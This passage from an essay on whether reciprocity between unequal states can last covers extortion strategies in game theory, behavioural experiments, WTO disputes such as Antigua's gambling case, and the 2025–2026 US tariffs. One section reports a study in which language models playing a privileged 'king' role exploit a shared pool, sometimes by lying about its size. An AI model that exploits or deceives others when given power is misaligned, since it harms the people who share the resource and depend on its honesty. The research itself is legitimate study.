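If the victim always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 on average and defects in the other 4. The extortioner then averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11, or 3.73 points a round, and the victim averages (7 × 3)/11, or 1.91. The extortioner's score is 2.73 points above P, three times the victim's margin of 0.91. The victim cannot do better than this. If it always defects, both players average 1 point, and because the rule ties the two scores together, partial resistance also leaves the victim with less than 1.91.

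A victim that cares only about its own score therefore submits, and the extortioner gets more than the 3 points it would get from fair cooperation. *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks* points out that a multiple of 1 turns the rule into tit for tat. But extortion has a weakness between equals, because the other player can also extort, and two extortioners get 1 point each.

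Resistance also hurts the extortioner more than the victim. With a multiple of 3, the extortioner loses three points for every point the victim gives up. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) matched people with either an extortionate or a generous opponent. The extortioners outscored all their human opponents but earned less than the generous players. People resented the unfairness and refused to cooperate fully, although this reduced their own earnings too.

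People seem to resist extortion less when they have no one to resent. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes long games in which people knew they were playing a computer. Extortion earned more than generosity, and more than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than they would have under mutual cooperation.

Unequal power makes resisting extortion less useful. Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (*Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, 2016) observed that most research on extortion had assumed that players have similar options inside and outside the game. They dropped this assumption in a model and an experiment, and found that extortionate strategies readily emerged once people differed in strategic power. Colnaghi and colleagues describe that power as the ability to choose one's partner. A player who can go elsewhere loses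 little when a partner stops cooperating, so its payoff from mutual defection (P) is high, and a partner's refusal to cooperate disciplines it less than it would an equal.

Two other experiments found that people accept unequal terms when the stronger side makes them clear. In the repeated game in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, the first player does best when both cooperate, but the second can earn more by sometimes defecting. Some second players defected occasionally but still cooperated more than half or three quarters of the time, depending on the procedure. First players cooperated more with them when they could see the second player's chosen odds of cooperating than when they saw only the results.

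*Peer effects on compliance with extortive requests* describes an earlier experiment with open demands. The two people in each pair had different endowments, and one could demand money from the other and punish a refusal. Because the game had a fixed end, theory predicted that nobody would punish and everyone would refuse. But the extortioners punished more often and more severely as they gained experience, and most victims paid.

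Extortion does not depend entirely on inequality. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, players had equal power but earned a bonus for outdoing their partner, and extortion then withstood attempts to punish it. A government that worries about relative gains has a similar incentive.

The experiments show what people do with modest sums of money, which is a weak guide to what a government will accept. Athens offered Melos a similar bargain. Its envoys said that the Melians could keep their land if they paid tribute, and that both sides would gain because Athens would not have to destroy them. The Melians refused, as some of the laboratory subjects did, but their refusal harmed them much more than it harmed Athens.

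### Unequal partners in a common project

Oliver Hauser, Christian Hilbe and two colleagues published a more general model in 2019, in which players can differ in how much money they have and how much good their contributions do. According to Colnaghi and colleagues' summary, extreme inequality in players' endowments prevents reciprocal cooperation, but unequal endowments can help when the rewards of cooperation are also unequal.

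A two-player game shows why. In each round, both players receive some money, which each can keep or put into a common pot. The pot multiplies each player's contribution by a number between 1 and 2, and the players split the total equally. If one keeps its money, the other never contributes again. The thresholds below come from the earlier formula, with T, R and P calculated separately for each player.

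| Money each round (A, B) | Multiplier (A's money, B's money) | A's minimum discount factor | B's minimum discount factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10, 10 | 1.6, 1.6 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 16, 4 | 1.6, 1.6 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 10, 10 | 1.9, 1.3 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 13, 7 | 1.9, 1.3 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 7, 13 | 1.9, 1.3 | 0.04 | 0.68 |

In the second row, A puts in 16 and gets back 16 from the full pot of 32, so it has no reason to contribute, however patient it is. In the last three rows, A's contributions are more productive than B's. With equal endowments, cooperation requires a discount factor of at least 0.37, because B can keep its own money and still share the return on A's contribution. Moving money from B to A lowers the requirement to 0.20, because B has less to withhold and more to lose. Moving money from A to B raises it to 0.68.

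Inequality of one kind can offset inequality of another. Equality matters in this model because each side must lose enough when the other stops cooperating. Equal wealth does not guarantee that if the partners differ in other ways.

### Language models with a boss or a king

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) tested what happens when one member of a group of language models has special powers. Four copies of the same model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. In each round, a player can take up to $30, and it earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what the group leaves in the pool. The remainder then doubles, up to a limit of $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 is left.

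In the first version, all four players are equal. In the second, one is a boss, who moves last after seeing what the others took. In the third, a king moves last and may take everything that remains. In the fourth, the king also announces the size of the pool beforehand and may lie about it. The table gives the average number of rounds the pool lasted, over five runs, for six of the eleven models.

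| Model | Equal players | With a boss | With a king | With a king who may lie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| o3 | 12.0 | 8.4 | 7.2 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12.0 | 7.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.0 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| o4-mini | 8.8 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Compared with the equal version, the share of runs that lasted the full 12 rounds across all eleven models fell by 34.5 percent with a boss, 72.7 percent with a king and 87.3 percent with a king who could lie. The more the dominant player took, the sooner the pool collapsed. The exceptions were kings who held back, such as Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash, which took only 15.2 percent of what the others left. Its pool lasted to the end in every run of the third version.

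A selfish king has no reason to empty the pool early, so these results are weaker evidence that power destroys cooperation than they look. Suppose the other three players take $15 each, leaving $75. If the king takes all of it, he earns $25 and the game ends. If he takes $15, he earns $20 and the pool grows back to $120, so he can do the same again and earn $240 over 12 rounds. A calculating king would wait and take everything in the last round. In the GPT-4o and o3 runs that Borah examined closely, the king took little until the last round and then took a large share.

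When Borah separately tested the models on choosing between an immediate grab and a sustainable policy, all six in the table picked the better course at least 92 percent of the time, so they seemed able to tell which was better. The early collapses therefore show that many models handle a privileged role badly, but not whether a far-sighted strong party would keep its word. The weaker players could also punish the king only by taking more themselves, which shrinks the pool for everyone.

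Borah took the design from a 2011 experiment by James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker, who had 280 people play in groups of four. Groups with a dominant member moved towards exhausting the shared resource. But each group played only once, so the weaker players could not retaliate in a later round, and the experiment did not test reciprocity.

### What counts as power

The studies define power differently, and some of their conclusions depend on the definition. Colnaghi and colleagues call a player strong if it gives more than it gets, whereas many people would call a state strong if it gets the larger share. Swapping the two labels in their model leaves the arithmetic unchanged, but at a = 0.5 the strong player then needs only a 0.27 chance of meeting again and the weak player needs 0.8. Inequality still makes the bargain harder to keep, but the weak side is now the one that breaks it.

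Power can also mean the ability to punish. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2016), in *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner’s Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment*, describe an earlier experiment in which unequal power to punish failed to stabilise cooperation. Players cooperated when their partner did, and punishment had no additional effect. Colnaghi and colleagues report that unequal power to punish did promote cooperation when Bone and colleagues let players choose how much to contribute, and hierarchy also helps in some simulations. How power is used probably matters more than who holds it. Colnaghi and colleagues cite an experiment by Shirli Kopelman in which a stronger player's ability to punish did more good when used for joint cooperation than for exploitation.

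For a bargain between states, the most useful measure is what each would lose if the bargain ended, compared with what it could gain by cheating. The size of a state's army or economy can be a poor guide to this. A great power that buys most of its supply of a vital mineral from one small country may lose more than the seller if the bargain ends, at least until it finds another supplier.

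## The case that a dominant state still has reasons to keep its bargains

A strong state can have reasons to keep a bargain with a much weaker one. If the bargain depends on what each side would lose by ending it, the weak state can try to give the strong one more to lose, most simply by paying it. Other states may also make a breach more damaging for the strong one, and a leading state may decide that it gains by limiting itself.

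### Paying the stronger side

Under the folk theorem, two sufficiently patient states can sustain any bargain that gives each more than its minmax payoff. Inequality should therefore change the terms of a bargain before it ends the bargain. Suppose two states each get 3 a round from open trade on equal terms (R), 5 from imposing tariffs alone (T) and 0 from facing them alone (S). In a tariff war (P), State A, the stronger, gets 3.2 and State B gets 0.5. A slightly prefers a tariff war to open trade on equal terms, so it is in Deadlock. But B loses 2.5 a round when trade breaks down, so it can afford to pay A to keep trade open.

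Suppose B pays A 1 point in every round in which B cooperates. Open trade is now worth 4 to A and 2 to B, and both prefer it to the tariff war. If A raises its tariffs while B keeps its market open and pays, A gets 6 points once and 3.2 in every later round. A therefore needs a discount factor of at least (6 − 4)/(6 − 3.2), or 0.71, to keep the bargain. If B raises its tariffs and stops paying, it gets 5 once and 0.5 in every later round, so it needs a discount factor of at least (5 − 2)/(5 − 0.5), or 0.67. The bargain holds if both discount factors are at least 0.71. The table gives the results for other payments.

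| B's payment each round | A's points from open trade | B's points from open trade | A's minimum discount factor | B's minimum discount factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | None is high enough | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.89 |

A larger payment makes A more reliable and B less so. The bargain is easiest to sustain at a payment of about 1.1, where both sides need a discount factor of at least 0.69. If A demands 2, B will cheat unless it is very patient. B can also make the bargain easier to sustain by paying only after A has opened its market in that round. A then gains less by cheating, and the bargain with a payment of 1 requires a discount factor of at least 0.67 instead of 0.71.

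Payments are also less wasteful than the lopsided bargain in which B always keeps its tariffs low and A does so only every other round. A averages 4 points under either arrangement, but B averages 2 with the payments and only 1.5 under the lopsided bargain.

B will never pay more than the 2.5 points it would lose in a tariff war, and A needs at least 0.2. If B could do nearly as well without A's market, with a P of 2.9 instead of 0.5, it would pay no more than 0.1 and the bargain would fail. B can therefore keep A in the bargain only because B depends on it too. The payments also have to be in a form A values. If A values them at only half of what B gives up, the lowest discount factor at which the bargain works rises from 0.69 to 0.78.

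Suppose A could conquer B and collect 5.5 points a round, leaving B with nothing. B would hand over up to 3 points to avoid this, and A would want more than 2.5. The difference is the half point that conquest would waste. If A could seize everything without damaging it, B would have nothing to offer.

### Keeping the payments coming

In a laboratory experiment by Charness, Fréchette and Qin (2005), people played a Prisoner's Dilemma with unequal payoffs. They cooperated much more often when they could first make binding offers to pay their partner for cooperating. Nobody can make a government's offer binding, so states have to pay in instalments and stop when the other side cheats.

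B also has to guess how patient A is. A payment of 0.5 would keep A to the bargain if A's discount factor were 0.9, but not if it were 0.8. Maor (2010), in *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors*, examined when permanent retaliation can still sustain cooperation between players who are unsure of each other's discount factor.

Fong and Surti (2009), in *The optimal degree of cooperation in the repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, worked out the best lasting bargains between players who differ in patience and can pay each other. In these bargains the impatient player repeatedly pays the patient one, and if their patience differs enough, the two cooperate only partially. A likely reason for the payments is that the impatient player gains by taking a benefit early and paying for it later. A dominant state with impatient leaders could therefore end up paying a weaker, more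 patient one.

Economists have studied similar designs for trade between a large and a small country. Park (2000), in *International trade agreements between countries of asymmetric size*, compared direct transfers with reciprocal tariff cuts. He found that the small country may have more bargaining power if the penalty for a breach is an end to all trade instead of a tariff war. Bond and Park (2002), in *Gradualism in Trade Agreements with Asymmetric Countries*, considered agreements that only one country is tempted to break. The most efficient agreement of this kind starts with some trade barriers and reaches free trade later.

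### Agreeing on unequal terms

At a discount factor of 0.9, any payment from B between 0.42 and 2.05 points can last, and theory does not predict which payment the two states will choose. Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, tested how much trouble this causes. In one of their games, two people receive 48 coins between them each round, and each gets a reward of 20 if their combined contributions reach a threshold.

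Suppose one player receives 36 coins and the other 12, their contributions are equally productive, and the threshold is 24 coins, half of the total. If each contributes 12 coins, the richer player ends the round with 44 and the poorer with 20. If each contributes half of what they have, they end with 38 and 26. Both rules can be defended as fair, but equal amounts favour the richer player and equal shares favour the poorer. Unequal endowments reduced the group's total payoff in this game, and pairs missed the threshold especially often in the early rounds.

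In a second game, the reward rose steadily with contributions, so giving everything was an obvious target. Pairs contributed about 70 percent of their money when they were equal, and also when the richer player was more productive. They still contributed about 55 percent when the richer player was less productive, although theory predicts that such a player will not give everything. *Social dilemmas among unequals* (2019), by Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, reports a similar earlier experiment. When the richer player was also more productive, most rich players gave the same share of their money as their partner, which could mean three times as many coins. People with an advantage will thus often keep to unequal terms if both sides can see a sensible rule behind them.

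### Whether tribute counts as reciprocity

B's payment would fail Keohane's test for specific reciprocity, because the two sides do not exchange things of equal value. Mitchell and Keilbach (2001), in *Situation Structure and Institutional Design*, also restrict the term, and their subtitle lists coercion and exchange as alternatives to reciprocity. They found that states harming each other in similar ways tend to build narrow institutions based on reciprocity within one issue. When the harm runs one way, as when an upstream country pollutes a river, states tend to link the problem to other issues.

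How equal a deal is also depends on the starting point. *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (2025) defines a rule between unequal players as fair if it keeps their payoffs on the line between mutual defection and mutual cooperation, so fair shares need not be equal. With a payment of 1, A gains 0.8 and B gains 1.5 compared with the tariff war. A has twice as many points as B in total, but B gets about two thirds of the combined gain.

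The arrangement is reciprocal in the sense that each state answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. B pays only while A keeps its tariffs low, and A loses 0.8 points a round if B stops. The word "reciprocal" becomes misleading when B's refusal no longer matters to A, or when A demands payment for not inflicting a harm it threatens. Both conditions apply to Athens's offer to Melos.

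### Why a leading state might limit itself

G. John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) is about states that come out of a major war much stronger than the others, such as Britain in 1815 and the United States in 1945. Such a state could impose its will, but it would have to keep coercing the others, and its lead would not last forever. Ikenberry argues that it may do better to accept limits on its power through institutions that give weaker states a say. Those states then have less reason to fear domination and comply more willingly, so leading them takes less effort. The rules may also go on protecting the leader's interests after its power has faded.

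A dominant state may keep its bargains to save the effort of coercing others or to insure against its own decline. Suppose it can get 4 points a year by exploiting its position and 1 point a year after losing it, while rules that it also obeys would bring it 3.5 points a year. If the effort of coercion reduces the 4 points by more than half a point, the rules are better from the start. If coercion takes no effort, the rules are worth accepting only as insurance, and their value depends on how soon the state will decline and whether the next powers will keep them. The table uses a discount factor of 0.9.

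| Years of dominance left | Lowest chance that the rules outlast dominance for restraint to pay |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 15 | 77% |
| 20 | No chance is high enough |

The motive to keep bargains as insurance against decline is thus weakest in a state that expects to stay ahead for a long time, and other countries have most to fear from such a state. Keeping bargains also reduces a state's need for coercion. That benefit does not depend on expecting decline, but it shrinks if coercion becomes easy.

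The main objection is that a state powerful enough to commit itself to rules can usually abandon them later. In 1944 the United States led the creation of a monetary order built on its promise to exchange foreign governments' dollars for gold. In August 1971 President Nixon suspended that promise and put a 10 percent surcharge on imports. By December the other industrial countries had agreed to exchange rates that suited American exporters better, and he lifted the surcharge. The United States stayed in the IMF and the GATT, which fits Ikenberry's view that institutions become harder to abandon as other states build their policies around them. But it dropped the rule that had become most burdensome to it.

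A leader may also restrain itself only towards its friends. *Do Hegemons Distribute Private Goods?* (Bussmann and Oneal, 2007) describes power-transition theory, in which the leading state runs the existing order for its own benefit, rewarding allies and penalising rivals. In this theory, war is most likely when a dissatisfied rival grows quickly. Such an order could still make the leader's allies easier to lead, but the states most likely to replace the leader would have little reason to keep its rules.

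### When other states join the punishment

When one partner retaliates against a strong state A whose P is 2.8, A loses 0.2 points a round, which deters it only if its discount factor is at least 0.91. Suppose A has many such partners and cheats one of them, gaining 2 points. If five partners retaliate, A loses 1 point a round and the minimum discount factor falls to 0.67. If ten do, it falls to 0.5. A group of weak states can therefore deter a breach that none of them could deter alone. Limão and Saggi make this point about developing countries in the WTO in *Size Inequality, Coordination Externalities and International Trade Agreements*.

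This assumes that A cheats one partner at a time. If A expects everyone to retaliate, it does better to cheat everyone at once. With ten identical partners, it then gains 20 points once and loses 2 in each later round, so the minimum returns to 0.91. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston proved a general version of this in 1990 for firms that compete in several identical markets. Joint punishment therefore helps mainly when temptations to cheat arise separately, as when a recession hits one industry, or when A values some of its deals much more than others.

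Suppose A has a second partner, C, whose market A needs badly, so that A's P in that relationship is 1. If C retaliates when A cheats B, A can gain at most 4 points by cheating both, and then loses 2.2 points a round. A keeps both bargains if its discount factor is at least 0.65. But C would lose 2 points a round by ending its own good arrangement with A to defend B's, so it will be tempted not to retaliate unless it expects A to cheat it next.

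Punishing is hardest for the weaker members of a coalition. *Punishment in bipartite societies* (2026) models two groups that share a project and differ in how well they can punish. Members of the weaker group lose more by punishing and do less damage, and they need a more productive project before they start to cooperate at the same level as the stronger group. Takashima (2018), in *International environmental agreements between asymmetric countries*, found that the stability of a treaty between two types of country depends on how their ratios of benefits to costs compare, not on how many countries there are of each type. Recruiting more countries of the same type may therefore do little for a treaty that gives one type too little reason to stay.

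### Refusing future deals

Reputation avoids part of this problem because a state that refuses to deal with a known cheat is protecting itself and does not have to make a sacrifice for the victim. The strong state then loses out on future agreements, including some with countries far more valuable to it than the one it cheated.

How much a dominant state loses from a bad reputation depends on what its new partners risk. With the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, a state gains by trying a deal with an unreliable power if the chance that the power will keep its word is above about 5 percent, as with tit for tat players among defectors. Even a power with a very bad reputation would therefore lose few trade partners. If being cheated once meant losing 50 points, as it might for a country that gave up its weapons, the chance would have to be above 72 percent. Reputation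 should therefore constrain a strong state most when it wants others to take large and irreversible risks on its word.

In laboratory games, people choose partners who cooperate, but according to *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality*, they also choose by wealth and productivity. Similarly, states might rather trade with a rich state that sometimes cheats than with a poor one that never does.

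A state's reputation on one issue may also not carry over to another. George Downs and Michael Jones argued in 2002 that states have several reputations, so breaking an environmental treaty may reveal little about whether a state will defend its allies. Outsiders learn more from a breach when they attribute it to a general willingness to break promises than when they blame a particular ministry, lobby or leader. The strong state therefore has good reason to encourage the second explanation.

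### Majeski's simulations

Refusal to deal also had the largest effect in simulations by the political scientist Stephen Majeski. In *Asymmetric Power Among Agents and the Generation and Maintenance of Cooperation* (2004), he placed sixty simulated states at random on a grid of 400 cells. Each played a repeated game with its immediate neighbours. States that earned enough points copied themselves into empty cells, and those that ran out disappeared.

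Majeski tested whether ten cooperative states could take over a world containing fifty that always defected. In some runs he gave the cooperative states extra power, either a payoff bonus of one point in every outcome or the right to refuse partners that had defected in three of their last six meetings. A state could refuse only partners poorer than itself. The table shows how often unconditional cooperators succeeded, counting runs in which cooperation later collapsed for a time.

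| Game | No extra power (5 runs each) | Payoff bonus (10 runs each) | Right to refuse partners (10 runs each) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0% | 20% | 70% |
| Chicken | 0% | 70% | 100% |
| Stag Hunt | 60% | 60% | 90% |

With so few runs, the smaller differences may be due to chance, but the right to refuse brought a large gain in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. States that could refuse to deal with a cheat did not need to punish it. They traded with one another and grew, while the defectors weakened each other. Neither kind of power helped in Deadlock, even when cooperative states outnumbered defectors five to one.

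These results seem to contradict those of Hauser and Colnaghi and their colleagues, in whose models great inequality destroys cooperation. The difference arises partly because Majeski gave power only to states that were already cooperative. His simulations therefore don't test whether power makes states cooperate, and his states never decide whether to keep their word. In *Do Exploitive Agents Benefit from Asymmetric Power in International Politics?*, Majeski (2005) then gave power to exploitative states as well. They benefited only in very restricted circumstances, which he thought unlikely to arise in world politics.

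The other part is that Majeski modelled power as one point added to every outcome. This leaves the differences between outcomes unchanged, so in his Prisoner's Dilemma the minimum discount factor under permanent retaliation is 0.5 with or without the bonus. The favoured state is richer, but its partner can still hurt it as much as before. In Hauser and colleagues' model, the others can no longer deter a player who has nearly all the money from defecting. Majeski's states never lose that ability to deter one another, because none can become so strong that a neighbour's defection stops hurting it.

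## Can weaker states make a stronger one pay? The record in trade

Trade provides the best measurements of how much a weak state can hurt a strong one, because customs offices record what each country sells to every other. Trade also has a court-like procedure that sets how much an injured state may retaliate.

### What the WTO allows

The WTO cannot fine a member that breaks a commitment. The injured government first asks for consultations, and if these fail, a panel of trade specialists rules on the complaint. The losing side could once appeal to a standing Appellate Body, but that body lost its quorum in December 2019 because the United States had blocked new appointments. From then on, a losing government could stall a ruling by appealing it, because the Appellate Body could no longer hear the case.

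If the losing government does not comply, the injured government may ask WTO members for permission to suspend concessions, usually by raising tariffs on the offender's goods. The suspension must match the value of the trade that the injured country is losing, and arbitrators settle disputes over the amount. The injured government should retaliate in the same sector if it can, then elsewhere under the same agreement, and only then under a different agreement, which trade lawyers call cross-retaliation. It cannot recover what it lost before it received permission.

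The equivalence rule limits how much a country may retaliate, but many small countries cannot retaliate even up to that limit. If a small country raises tariffs on a large one's goods, its own shoppers and firms pay more, while the large country's exporters can sell most of the goods elsewhere. The large country resembles State A with a P of 2.8, which loses little when one partner retaliates.

Retaliation between large economies has a mixed record. From 1999 the United States put extra tariffs on about $117 million of European goods a year because the European Union (EU) banned beef from hormone-treated cattle, but the EU kept the ban. In December 2003, President Bush ended his tariffs on steel days before the EU was due to retaliate against about $2.2 billion of American exports. American manufacturers that used steel had also lobbied against those tariffs.

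### Antigua and online gambling

Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country of about 100,000 people, had licensed online casinos that served American customers. The United States prosecuted foreign suppliers of online gambling, and in 2003 Antigua complained to the WTO. It argued that the United States had promised to open its market for recreational services when it signed the WTO's agreement on services. The United States replied that it had never meant to include gambling, an argument Antigua called "disingenuous". WTO members adopted a final ruling against the United States in April 2005.

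The United States did not comply to the WTO's satisfaction, and the two sides went to arbitration over the amount of retaliation. InformationWeek reported that Antigua claimed $3.4 billion in losses and that the United States put them at $500,000. In December 2007 the arbitrators set the amount at $21 million a year. This was far below Antigua's claim because they assumed that the United States could have complied by opening only remote betting on horse races. The sum was more than 1 percent of Antigua's yearly output, but about $1.50 in every million dollars of American output.

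Antigua could sanction few American services without harming itself, so the arbitrators let it retaliate against intellectual property instead, as IP-Watch (2013) explained. Antigua could suspend protection for American copyrights and sell films, music or software without paying their owners, up to $21 million a year. This form of retaliation seemed well suited to a small country because its citizens would get cheaper goods instead of more expensive ones, and the loss would fall on companies with influence in Washington.

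Isaac Wohl, an analyst at the US International Trade Commission, thought that such suspensions might give small countries more leverage against large ones, but that carrying them out could be difficult and costly. Other countries would still have protected the copyrights, so Antigua could lawfully have sold the copies only in its own small market, which limited this form of retaliation too.

WTO members gave Antigua formal permission to retaliate in January 2013, but it had not done so by June 2014, according to IP-Watch (2014). In September 2017 its ambassador, Ronald Sanders, told the WTO that the losses exceeded $200 million and that Antigua had rejected an American offer of about $2 million the previous November. IP-Watch (2017) quoted him as saying that Antigua still had the option of suspending copyright. Fourteen years after complaining, Antigua had won its case but received neither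 market access nor compensation. An undated page of the Office of the United States Trade Representative, *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*, lists the dispute as pending.

Brazil made the same threat with more success. It had won a case against American cotton subsidies, and in 2010 it prepared to raise tariffs on $591 million of American goods and suspend intellectual property rights. The United States agreed to pay $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers, and in 2014 it ended the dispute with a final $300 million. Brazil had a much larger market than Antigua and a much larger award. But even Brazil got mostly money, and the United States kept subsidising its cotton growers in other ways.

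### Who complains and who gets results

In a 2005 study of trade disputes from 1995 to 2000, the economist Chad Bown identified the countries whose exporters were harmed by a contested measure, and compared those that joined the litigation with those that stayed out. Countries were less likely to join if they had little power to retaliate, were poor, relied on the other side for aid or had a preferential trade agreement with it.

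In a 2004 study, Bown examined trade disputes that began between 1973 and 1998, measuring a complaint's success by how much the accused country then opened its market for the disputed product. Complaining countries did better when the accused country depended more on selling to them, and so had more to lose from their tariffs.

Both results fit the claim that reciprocity needs rough equality, but they are only correlations. Governments also settle some disputes before anyone files a complaint, so the strongest threats may leave no record. Countries with large markets tend to have more trade lawyers too. Bown controlled for income, but no study of this kind can separate all such advantages from the power to retaliate.

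### Trade as a game among 126 economies

In *The Instability of Globalization*, as the American tariffs of 2018 spread, Krapohl, Ocelík and Walentek modelled trade as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between every pair of 126 real economies. These were the WTO's members, with the EU counted as one and a few small countries left out for lack of data.

Each state's payoffs depend on four measurements: the partner's output, the distance between the two capitals, the share of each economy that goes to exports, and the state's own average tariff. Write e for a country's export share, t for its average tariff and k for its partner's output divided by the square root of the distance. State A's payoffs against State B are then:

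- T = e(A) × k, if A sells freely in B's market and protects its own;
- R = (e(A) − t(A) × e(B)) × k, if both open their markets;
- P = 0, if both protect;
- S = −t(A) × e(B) × k, if only A opens.

Putting these into the formula for permanent retaliation, (T − R)/(T − P), gives a minimum discount factor of t(A) × e(B)/e(A). The partner's size and distance cancel out, as size did in the earlier example, where the deal was worth a thousand times less to one side. If A has an average tariff of 3 percent and exports 10 percent of its output, and B exports 20 percent of its own, A's minimum discount factor is only 0.06.

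Antigua's small size limited the harm it could do in return when the United States kept its gambling laws, but it did not affect what the United States gained by keeping them.

Krapohl and colleagues first ran ten rounds in which every country played tit for tat. China, the EU and the United States all gained, though the United States gained less than the other two. They then had the United States defect in every round while all the others retaliated. The United States profited in the first round and gained nothing afterwards. Overall, it lost more than China or the EU, because those two could still trade with each other and with everyone else.

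The next simulations ran for thousands of rounds, and each country made errors, acting at random 10 percent of the time. Countries copied successful strategies, and conditional strategies such as tit for tat lost 5 percent of their gains to monitoring. China and the United States began as constant defectors, and Canada, Mexico and the EU as unconditional cooperators. In the run that Krapohl and colleagues present with all the other countries playing tit for tat, constant defection took over the whole population after about 4,700 rounds. When the other countries instead forgave 30 percent of defections, their generous rule won after about 2,800 rounds, and the population then earned more than three times as much per round.

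Even with generosity, once countries sometimes switched strategy at random, cooperation rose and fell in waves through the end of the 50,000-round simulation. Krapohl and colleagues compare the 30 percent with the roughly 30 percent of claims that defendants win at the WTO. The comparison is loose, because a defendant that wins has broken no rule and its partner has nothing to forgive.

They conclude that countries should forgive accidents but retaliate forcefully against deliberate protection, because concessions would reward it and lead others to copy it. The result also depends on everyone retaliating, and in 2025 almost no country did.

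### The American tariffs of 2025 and 2026

In early 2025 President Trump put tariffs on imports from Canada, Mexico and China, citing drug trafficking. In April he added tariffs of at least 10 percent on all trading partners, with higher rates for dozens of them. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), these applied regardless of existing trade agreements. He relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law on emergencies.

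China answered with a 34 percent tariff, the same as the new American rate. Within a week of announcing his rate, Trump raised it to 84 percent and a day later to 125 percent, which brought the total on most Chinese goods to 145 percent. China matched these increases up to 125 percent. It also began to require export licences for seven rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for the strong magnets in cars, industrial motors and weapons. China mines about 60 percent of the world's rare earths and refines 91 percent, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

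In May 2025 the two governments cut these tariffs to 30 percent on the American side and 10 percent on the Chinese side. In June, after some carmakers had stopped production for lack of magnets, China agreed to approve more licences, and the United States agreed to lift new limits on sales of chip-design software and ethane. China widened its controls in October, and Trump threatened a further 100 percent tariff. He withdrew the threat when he met President Xi Jinping in South Korea at the end of the month. China suspended the wider controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

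Most other governments bargained without retaliating. The EU prepared tariffs on €93 billion of American goods but shelved them. In July 2025 it accepted an American rate of 15 percent on most of its exports and promised to abolish its tariffs on American industrial goods. Japan also accepted 15 percent and promised $550 billion of investment. More than 20 trading partners agreed to open their markets or made deals, according to News India Times' *Trump proposes new tariffs on China, Europe, India and other trade partners* (2026).

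On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs, and the administration turned to other laws. From 24 February it imposed a 10 percent tariff on all countries under a statute that limits such tariffs to 150 days. When that tariff expired in July, the administration imposed tariffs of 10 to 12.5 percent on 60 economies, saying they had failed to keep out goods made with forced labour.

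On 25 November 2026 the USTR proposed further tariffs on 14 economies, saying that their governments' policies had created too much manufacturing capacity. The tariffs are not yet in force (Wiley Rein, *USTR Announces Affirmative Section 301 Determinations And Proposes New Tariffs*, 2026). Hearings begin on 25 January 2027.

China's truce with the United States runs to 10 January 2027. China keeps a 10 percent tariff on American goods and has suspended a further 24 percentage points. It has also suspended its December 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which was a response to American limits on chip exports. That suspension now lasts until 27 January.

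These extensions of about two months resemble Oye's example of splitting a large deal into instalments, since each side can stop soon after the other cheats. China has also kept some restrictions. In Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), the analyst Bonnie Glaser notes that general licensing remains and that China still prohibits sales to the American military. China's rare earth exports to the United States in the first half of 2026 were about 20 percent below their average for 2022 to 2024, according to Chinese customs figures in 24tv.ua's *Торгова війна на паузі* (2026).

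### Markets, courts and retaliation

Not every American retreat in this period was a response to retaliation. On 9 April 2025 Trump suspended the higher rates for most countries for 90 days. Share prices had fallen by more than 10 percent in two days, and the interest rate on American government bonds was rising. The suspension benefited governments that had not retaliated and left out China, which had. So market turmoil explains the first retreat better than any foreign tariff. But the two causes overlap, because about half of the fall in share prices came on the day China announced its 34 percent tariff.

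The Supreme Court's ruling did not result from foreign pressure. The plaintiffs were small American businesses and 12 states. The ruling removed the emergency tariffs on both China and the EU. It came almost four months after the truce in South Korea, so it cannot explain what China had already obtained, although doubts about whether the tariffs were legal may have weakened the American position during the talks.

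American importers now have a remedy Antigua never had. According to Mondaq's *Tariff Recovery Litigation* (2026), the customs service has refunded large amounts of the tariffs the Court struck down, whereas the WTO offers nothing for past losses. The government is still contesting refunds for importers that did not sue, as ABC News' *Government fights trade judge's order for tariff refunds to all importers* (2026) reported in August.

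The courts have done more to make tariffs legally difficult to impose than to lower them. The 10 percent tariff of February 2026 took effect four days after the Supreme Court's decision. In May the Court of International Trade ruled 2 to 1 against it, but an appeals court suspended that judgment and the tariff stayed in force for its full term. Importers and states have also challenged the forced-labour tariffs, and the trade court heard the case on 30 September.

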